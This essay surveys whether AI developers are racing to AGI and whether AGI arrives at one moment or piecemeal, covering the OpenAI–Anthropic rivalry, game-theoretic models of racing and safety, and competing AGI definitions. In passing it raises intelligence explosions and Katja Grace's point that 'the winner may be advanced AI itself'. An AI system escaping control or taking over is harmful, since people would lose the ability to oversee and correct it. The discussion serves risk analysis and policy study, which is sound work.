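# Is there an AI race between developers, and will AGI arrive at one moment or piece by piece?

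## What the two disputes are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies say they aim to build it, and journalists, politicians and some of the companies' own executives describe them as racing to get there first. Critics object to this description on two grounds. Some doubt that there is a race, because a race has a finish line and a winner and they see neither. Some, often the same people, doubt that AGI will arrive as a single event, and expect AI to overtake people in one kind of work after another.

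The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. At the end of 2026 the main ones are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are trying to join them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind. Governments also talk of an AI race, usually between the United States and China, and much of the literature is about them. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a critic who calls the stronger versions of that story a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West. To the extent that there is a race to AGI, the critic says, it is among mostly American companies.

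### Race, competition, arms race

A race in the strict sense is a contest with a finish, in which the order of arrival decides who gets the prize. Two inventors of the same device are in such a race, because in most countries the patent goes to whoever files first. The slower inventor may have the better design and still get nothing, and there is no point in hurrying once the first application is in. EA Forum's *AI race*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a technology race in this sense, as a "winner-take-all" contest in which the first team to develop the technology gets all or most of its benefits.

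Two supermarkets in the same town are in ongoing competition. One may be busier this year and the other next year. Neither ever reaches a point where it has won, and both can make money for decades.

An arms race has no finish, and each side's effort cancels the other's. People who send junk email and people who write filters against it are in an arms race. Every improvement on one side forces the other to respond, so both work harder each year and neither ends up far from where it started. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, described the logic in Time in 2023: two enemies both spend money on weapons and neither gains a relative advantage, yet whoever stops spending loses. Most writing about an AI arms race is about states. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays that question the phrase, is also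 about states.

A race in the strict sense needs four things.

1. A finish. There has to be some state of affairs that a developer can reach and that settles the contest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a counterexample: "there is no GDP race". Countries all want to grow, but no level of national income counts as having won.
2. A prize that depends on order. Coming first has to bring something that coming second does not. If the second company to build AGI earns as much from it as the first, the two dates will interest mainly historians.
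3. A lead that can be kept. Whoever is ahead has to stay ahead long enough to collect the prize, which is hard if rivals can copy the work, hire away the people who did it, or simply catch up.
4. Rivals who react to one another. At least two developers have to be trying to win, and each has to change its pace because of what the other does. A lone company hurrying to meet its own deadline isn't racing anybody.

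A laboratory can be the first to pass a famous test without gaining anything that its rivals won't have within months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states, take the finish line of an AI race to be a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that its holder could dominate all rivals and stop them from catching up. They find it unclear what else could serve as a finish line. Between companies, a smaller prize might be enough, such as a hold on customers who would find it hard to switch later. Whether coming first brings any such prize is a question of fact, though how large the prize must be for the contest to count as a "race" is partly a matter of definition.

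The same two philosophers list what people usually assume when they urge a country to race: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it alone would give a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. These assumptions largely, but not completely, overlap with the four conditions. For example, the assumption about national safety is a reason to care who wins, but a race could exist without it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AGI would bring such an advantage and whether others are bound to race, and in 2025 they did not think a race to AGI was under way.

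Companies were plainly moving fast, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that many people building AI very fast is different from a situation in which going fast is the best selfish move. If chess champions played ferociously in a hall where all the prizes were for checkers, they would be playing chess, but in an important sense it would not be a chess tournament, and they would have misjudged what would win prizes. Grace thinks the difference matters because people use the existence of a race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others for the sake of speed and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications require the incentives to be those of a race, and the companies' speed does not establish that they are.

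A commenter on *AI as a Trojan horse race* said that people confuse an arms race with a race to a finish line. The commenter thought AI was more like an arms race, unless AI turns out to be able to speed up its own development a great deal.

### The word AGI, and two views of how it arrives

The term "AGI" is older than any of today's frontier developers. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel (2011) recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in 1997. In his paper, *Nanotechnology and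 International Security*, Gubrud warned that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing could set off a new arms race between states. He wrote that no country was in the lead in molecular manufacturing "because there isn't any race and no one is even close", and predicted that a race would probably begin once success looked about five years away.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original goal, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* The word "general" marks the contrast with "narrow" AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses AGI for systems that would do most cognitive tasks at least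 as well as the most competent humans, while OpenAI's charter uses it for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Definitions differ enough that a few people think AGI already exists, and Fortune (2026) reported several recent attempts to measure it more rigorously.

One view is that AGI will arrive in an "AGI moment", an identifiable event that changes the situation at once. The usual argument for this is that AI good enough at AI research would help build better AI, which would do the research better still, and so on. Researchers call the result of this feedback an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues note that it could take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it very quickly. If this view is right, a short period matters more than all the years before it, and it also matters who is ahead when that period begins.

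The rival view is that AGI arrives piecemeal. In her newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)*, the San Francisco writer Jasmine Sun says AGI is "not like nuclear weapons, where you either have it or you don't", and is already arriving "in fits and starts". She points out that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letters in "strawberry". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had moved partway toward this view by 2024. In an interview that year, quoted by Scientific American, he said that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would not even agree on the year it arrived.

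The idea of an AGI moment combines two claims: that someone could date the event, and that it would make an immediate difference. Sun accepts something like the first claim but rejects the second, predicting that some company will announce it has reached AGI, people will argue online about whether it counts, regulators will take another look, and the outside world will seem much the same as the day before. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) address the shape of AGI more than its timing. They suggest that AGI may come through societies of AI agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. They still expect an intelligence explosion, but a social one.

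### How the disputes fit together

Whether there is a race and how AGI arrives are separate questions, so there are four pairs of answers.

| | AGI arrives at one moment | Abilities arrive piecemeal |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a race** | One developer will reach AGI first, and its advantage will then grow so fast that nobody else can catch up. | There will be no single AGI day, but some particular ability or market will bring a lasting advantage to whoever gets there first. |
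| **There is no race** | AGI will be a recognisable event, but the first developer to reach it will gain nothing lasting from having been first. | Abilities will keep arriving one by one, the lead will change hands, and several developers will prosper side by side. |

The view in the top left cell is the most familiar. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas spread together among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would come suddenly, and whoever got there first would "seize lasting dominance". The policymakers applied this reasoning to China, but it applies just as well to a company and its competitors.

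The reasons for believing in an AGI moment but denying that there is a race are less obvious. The most natural is that rivals might follow the first developer so closely that the order hardly matters. Grace gave a darker reason in her article for Time. In a classic arms race, some party could in theory get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case the developer would not benefit from arriving first. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons that he can at least sprint more carefully than someone else would.

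Somebody who expects AGI to arrive piece by piece may still see a race, because they think one ability matters more than all the others. The obvious candidate is AI research. Sun attributes this strategy to Anthropic, which she says intends to win by automating AI research first, "hence why Claude excels at coding". This goal is much nearer than AGI, and a model could meet it without being able to plan a wedding or run a hospital.

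Fierce rivalry is compatible with all four cells. Airlines have competed over the same routes for generations and match each other's fares within hours, but their competition has no finish. When two AI companies watch each other closely and hurry to respond, they provide evidence for one condition of a race, that rivals react to each other. The finish, the prize and the lead each need separate evidence.

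### A short history of the rivalry

DeepMind, which Legg founded in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, was the first well-funded company to make AGI its goal, and Google bought it in 2014. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that the book briefly alarmed Musk, Bill Gates and others, and that Musk then turned to trying to build AGI himself and "control as much of it as he could". This account is unfriendly to Musk. He, Altman and several researchers set up OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, partly so that Google would not have the field to itself.

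By then the language of racing was spreading. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, thought that it reflected real changes in strategy, including competition between industry research groups for a small pool of talented people. Inside OpenAI it had already caused a quarrel. The journalist Kevin Roose reconstructed the episode for The Atlantic in September 2026 after more than 150 interviews, and Long Yue, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！* ("A break that changed the AI landscape"), summarised his account for Chinese readers. In 2017, short of money as Musk withdrew, two of OpenAI's leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, floated a plan to auction rights to its future AGI among governments. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there, wrote to them that December that the plan would worsen an arms race. (OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming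 an international project and had never considered selling AGI to any country.)

During talks over a billion-dollar investment by Microsoft, Amodei also fought to protect a clause in OpenAI's charter committing the company to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. Such a promise makes most sense to people who see AGI as a finish line that one project can approach before the others. Amodei lost faith in Altman, and in December 2020 he and six colleagues left and went on to found Anthropic.

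The public part of this history began with ChatGPT. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman at once told staff to fast-track a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. This is one of the clearest cases of one developer changing its pace because of another.

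By the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were competing over nearly everything. "It's all-out war between these guys," said Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena; he expected each new release from one to bring a release from the other. OpenAI was telling investors that Anthropic overstated its revenue by billions of dollars by counting money it passed on to Amazon and Google. Anthropic replied that it followed established practice. Both were also hurrying to go public, and the word "race" fits rather well here because the first listing is a definite finish. An analyst, Gil Luria, thought that the company that listed first would set the pattern for how frontier developers report their finances. Bankers working for both companies put up internal barriers after executives on each side pressed them about the other's plans. Anthropic announced a confidential filing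 with regulators on June 1, and OpenAI followed a week later.

In September some of the same people began calling for slower development. On September 9 Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that OpenAI wanted the race slowed. Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on frontier developers to deliberately slow improvements to their models. Altman and Musk quickly put their names to it and Hassabis did so more cautiously, by Goertzel's account, while the White House pushed back. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, wrote that week that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic had produced a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models.

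## How a race can make developers less careful: the formal models

People who worry about a race to AGI mostly worry that it will make developers careless. Testing a model and fixing the problems that turn up both take time, so a company that fears a rival may do less of each, even if everyone who works there would rather be careful. Several philosophers and economists have modeled this worry mathematically. Their models help to show which features of a race cause the carelessness and what happens when one of those features is missing, but they can't settle whether AI developers are in a race.

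### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, because no other team builds an AI.

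A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") measures how much the team minds somebody else winning. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case to work through is the one in which everybody knows everybody's capability. Let the leader be ahead of the next team by d, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − d. If it accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e when it does, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e). So the follower gains by overtaking only if

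s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, since its expected payoff equals its safety level, s. But if s is above d/e, the follower will reduce its own safety and overtake the leader. The leader can therefore set s at d/e, or at full safety if d/e is more than 1.

With a lead of d = 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
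|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

To check the middle row, suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. The follower would overtake, because it could do so with safety just under 0.4 and expect a payoff of almost 0.4, whereas second place would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, both options would be worth 0.2 to the follower, so it would gain nothing by overtaking.

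Developers in this model take risks because of the race, not because they are reckless by temperament. With e = 1, the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster even though it is ahead and would much prefer to slow down. Doubling its lead would reduce that risk exactly as much as halving the enmity.

### More teams and more information

Each team's capability in the model is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide who wins, so teams gain little by skimping on safety. When µ is close to 0, skimping on safety is almost the only way to win, and the teams take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the danger under three assumptions about what the teams know.

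If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level and each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds a little danger in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so more teams and more enmity both mean less safety.

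With µ = 2 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks with safety, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

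The odder result is that ignorance is always safest. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to treat a cut in safety as a gamble: it may change the outcome, but it may equally add danger to a race the team was going to win or lose regardless. Once the leader knows that a rival is just behind, the same cut decides the race, and close rivals are common enough for this to matter. (When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though still not as safe as none.)

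In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively in the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is less true now that companies can see how a rival's newest public model scores on the usual tests soon after its release.

### The assumptions behind the result

The trade-off between safety and speed is built into the score. If precautions did not slow teams down, every team would choose complete safety and enmity would make no difference. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected that teams need some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. For example, customers will not keep paying for a coding agent that deletes their files. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to take such precautions, and the model applies to the remaining ones, such as safeguards against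 rare disasters that no customer has yet experienced.

The model also assumes a single race with one winner, so a developer can't come second and still do well by selling a slightly worse product, or try again later. Enmity, e, partly captures these possibilities. If the loser gets a share of the benefits, its payoff rises towards 1 and e falls towards 0, so the leader can justify full safety even with a tiny lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering e deliberately by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Many small prizes would have a similar effect, because losing any one of them would not matter much.

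Finally, the only downside to racing in this model is the danger, so no team ever gives up. Real frontier AI research also costs billions of dollars, so a company that expects to lose has a good reason to drop out and save its money.

### What patent races add

Economists had already studied races in which competitors can drop out. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues examined when a patent race stays competitive and when it turns into a monopoly.

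The first model has two firms competing for a patent, each with a chance of discovery that grows with experience. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both firms'. If one firm starts earlier, the other drops out immediately, however small the head start, even though it could still get lucky and win. If both carried on, the early firm would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. After that it would never quit, and the late firm, still losing money, would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the late firm gives up at the start.

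The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader and become the new favourite. This can happen when research comes in stages. A firm that trails in the first stage may still make the preliminary breakthrough first, and then the old leader has a reason to leave. Leapfrogging can also happen through secrecy. In a second model, each firm can stand still, take one step or sprint by taking two steps in every period, with two steps costing more than twice as much as one. Firms see each other's progress only a period late. When they are level near the end, both sprint. A firm that is one step behind sometimes sprints and sometimes gives up. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader slows to one step per period. A bigger prize makes close rivals sprint for longer but does not bring back a firm that is two steps behind.

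The patent models don't include disasters, but like *Racing to the Precipice*, they predict that a race is most frantic when two competitors are nearly level. They also give a reason to doubt that frontier AI is a simple race for one prize, because Meta and xAI have been behind for a good while and have kept spending. Either they think they can leapfrog the leaders, or they think the market has room for several companies, which bears on whether first place really pays.

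The two approaches differ on the effect of information. Fudenberg and colleagues found that as the delay in observing a rival shrinks, the race gets closer to the case in which the follower drops out at once. Better information ends the race early in their model because followers can leave.

### Changing the size of the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, represents the importance of coming first with an adjustable number. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. More research makes those models arrive sooner, but it also increases the danger because safety research has had less time to accumulate. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of them all. When the number is zero, a lottery decides who gets the commercial prize, regardless of speed. When it is very large, the first company to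 arrive takes everything. In Gan's baseline, which lies in between, a company one year ahead of both of its rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

A company in this model keeps slowing down as long as an extra month of delay removes enough danger to be worth the wait. How much is enough depends on who is deciding. Three companies acting together would accept another month if it cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which is just the ordinary cost of getting their money later. A company acting alone demands

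Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r is that ordinary monthly cost of waiting, κ (the adjustable number) is how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. In the baseline this comes to 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 points. The cost of waiting counts three times because each company weighs only a third of the danger it adds. Everything else comes from the contest for the prize.

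Gan then followed the companies through a "takeoff", from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| How the prize works | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest twice as decisive | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
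| One rule sets the pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as inputs rather than estimates. Gan also chose the baseline value of κ so that the companies would race at the speed in the scenario, so a large role for the prize is partly built in. These choices make the size of the results less trustworthy than their direction. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for about 44% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65%. (Both shares are averages over the order in which the causes are removed.)

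Judging by the last two rows, sharing the prize would remove most but not all of the danger, because each company would still ignore the harm its speed could do to the others. In Gan's model, complete openness would fix both problems. If every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would move everyone towards the same danger. Companies would therefore slow to the pace a common rule would set. Actual open releases, however, come late, leave things out, and also help foreign competitors.

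Requiring more safety work reduces risk less than one might hope. In Gan's model, when the share of computing power that every company used for safety rose from 5% to 25%, the racing companies responded by doing more capability research, and the risk fell only from 75% to 54%.

In Gan's model, as in the 2013 one, risk rises with the number of competitors. His baseline risk is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a fixed pool of resources divided among firms. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

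### A dangerous contest without a finish

In every model so far, somebody eventually finishes the race. Drew Fudenberg, who worked on the 1983 patent models, has since developed a model without an end point. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and never finish. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, a disaster may strike that permanently ends both firms' profits.

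The two firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does. What they do depends on how the risk of disaster, λ, compares with two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race. The danger is so small that racing beats pacing even for the two of them together.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and constant racing cannot. A firm in the lead would do better to slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.
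- If λ is between the cutoffs, both patterns can sustain themselves. The firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a risk of 0.9 puts the firms in the middle region, where the outcome depends on expectations.

So two firms in ongoing competition can push each other past the point of safety without being in a race in the strict sense. The danger depends on how much each firm's progress hurts the other. The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it nearly disappears when β is small. A firm that loses few customers when its rival improves has little reason to match the rival's speed.

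Fudenberg and Koh also looked at secrecy and came to the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps if outsiders can inspect unreleased systems. If a new AI system stays inside the company for some months before anyone else can see it, a firm that has promised to pace itself could race during those months and build a lead before its rival found out. The longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes, and beyond a certain length pacing breaks down unless the danger is very high.

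The two results are compatible because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. With information about their rivals, they can see when cutting safety would win, and no rival can respond afterwards. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same information to monitor each other and retaliate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with every new release, so the repeated version looks closer to their situation. But if AGI arrives at one moment, the last stretch before it might resemble the one-off version, and knowing that a rival was close behind might then do harm.

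### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if neither defects than if both do. Many people describe AI development this way. A report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research institute RAND is titled *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view to people who urge their country to race. They reject it, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race.

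Katja Grace has pointed out that the winner of the race may be the AI itself. This is an objection to the payoffs in these models, since finishing first could then be worse than not racing. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace noted that people eat almost no sand, even without a treaty against it, because hardly anyone would benefit from eating it. The same reasoning would apply to AI that is sufficiently dangerous to its maker. In Time, she listed factors that could change the game being modeled, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up.

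*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, turns the objection into arithmetic. Call the value of winning +1, of losing to a rival's safe AI −1, and of disaster −9. If nobody builds, nothing changes, and if both build, each has an even chance of being first. One developer's expected payoffs then look like this:

| | Disaster risk 5% | Disaster risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
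| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival does not | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Its rival builds, it does not | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk of disaster, building is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a developer whose rival has stopped does better by stopping too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will turn up. The game changes from the first kind to the second at a risk of W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss in a disaster. Here that is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The same post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

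Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes, does not accept that the numbers are so favourable. He argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If a rival builds it secretly and it works, it is too late to retaliate. He thinks restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of disaster well above 50%. On the post's arithmetic, the threshold is 50% only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good, so the disagreement is largely about how the two compare. A commenter suggested that they might be about equal for some of the people in charge. An executive who believes that advanced AI could cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever.

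Even in a stag hunt, a developer that expects its rival to build does better by building too. This is a more serious problem for Grace's argument than the exact numbers. In the right-hand column of the table, building yields −1.8 and holding back yields −2.6. Making the disaster ten times worse would not help, because the developer is exposed to it whether or not it builds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that the shared catastrophe cancels out of the comparison, so the choice depends on the fear of coming second.

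That cancellation holds only if the danger is the same whether one developer builds or two. If a second developer adds danger, because its AI could also go wrong or because competition makes both sides cut corners, stopping alone may be worthwhile. The post's author conceded this in the comments, and it is one of the factors on Grace's list.

I think Grace is right that nobody can assume a prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who does should give an estimate of the danger. Her argument changes what would be needed for everyone to stop, but it does not make it safe to stop alone. In a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to enforce an agreement, whereas in a stag hunt each side mainly needs good evidence that the other has stopped. Without that evidence, things can still go badly. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their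 rivals stop. When they cannot properly observe whether their rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to quit.

### What one could check

The models lead to different expectations about how developers should behave:

| Model | What developers should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Cut precautions when the top two are close, and restore them when one pulls away |
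| Fudenberg and colleagues | Give up when far behind; ease off when far ahead |
| Gan | Keep up their speed under rules that cover safety but not pace |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Slow down together more readily when each can see the other's unreleased models |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep going even when a rival has verifiably stopped |
| Stag hunt | Stop when a rival has verifiably stopped |

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development, and Gan expects that it will not slow them down. The last two rows of the table cover what developers do when rivals pause, and there were some cases of this in 2026.

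Outsiders can measure the gap between two companies' public models fairly well. Precautions are harder to observe, and the time a company spends testing a finished model before release only roughly indicates them. Some researchers have therefore put people into artificial races. In one, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players act as companies and choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but every unsafe choice adds to the risk that the player will lose everything at the end, including the prize.

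In another experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and people also adjusted to their opponent's last move. This fits the version of the 2013 model in which each team knows only its own capability and weaker teams take more risks. It fits less well with the patent models, in which a player who is far enough behind gives up.

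## Whether anyone can say when AGI has arrived

In a laboratory experiment on racing, the experimenter decides when the race is over, but nobody has that role for AGI. Developers, investors and researchers each use their own definitions, and some of these could be met years apart.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Applying that definition literally would mean listing the work people do for pay, deciding how much each kind is worth, and checking that machines do most of it better. OpenAI's closest test to this is GDPval, which uses realistic tasks from several dozen occupations. But OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, whose release in September 2026 prompted new claims that AGI had arrived. The news site EconoTimes (2026) therefore left open whether Astra meets the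 charter's definition.

Even with a full set of results, people could still disagree about whether AGI had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that the economic value of work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If nurses' pay doubled, nursing would make up a larger share of the total value of work, and an AI system could stop qualifying as AGI even though it hadn't changed.

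Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, replaced the single threshold with a grid. It rates a system by whether it handles one kind of task or a wide range, and by how well it performs compared with people. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the main performance levels as competent (better than 50% of people), expert (90%), virtuoso (99%) and superhuman (better than everyone). AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is superhuman on this scale, but only at Go. The level below competent is "emerging", for systems roughly as good as an unskilled person. The version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places ChatGPT and its early rivals at that level.

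*From AGI to ASI*, a report from June 2026, uses "AGI" for the competent level. It describes current models as already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough", and adds that the first AGI will therefore be superhuman at many tasks. Anyone using the grid also has to decide which people to compare the machine with. The 2024 version uses skilled adults, so a machine rated expert at translating Japanese has to beat 90% of the people who can translate Japanese, whereas *From AGI to ASI* uses the median human, who knows no Japanese.

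*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The group included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI critic Gary Marcus. They started from a theory of intelligence that psychologists had developed from a century of ability tests, and adapted the tests for machines. The tests cover ten abilities worth 10 points each, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

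| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and still know it later. The ten abilities have equal weight, so a model could score 90% while forgetting every conversation as soon as it ended. It still wouldn't be AGI under this definition, which requires 100%.

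These scores predate the models of 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definition, also concludes that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet this definition, because it requires parity in every ability and their abilities are uneven. It points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

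For newer models, the evidence under this definition is mostly anecdotal. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, who asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he was "babysitting it for three hours". He found the models astounding but thought they had "absolutely" not reached the standard of a well-educated adult. This is only one task, and GPT-5.6 came a generation before Astra. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search the earlier parts of it, which partly compensates for its forgetting. Whether that counts as memory is debatable, because Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately so that a workaround can't mask a missing one.

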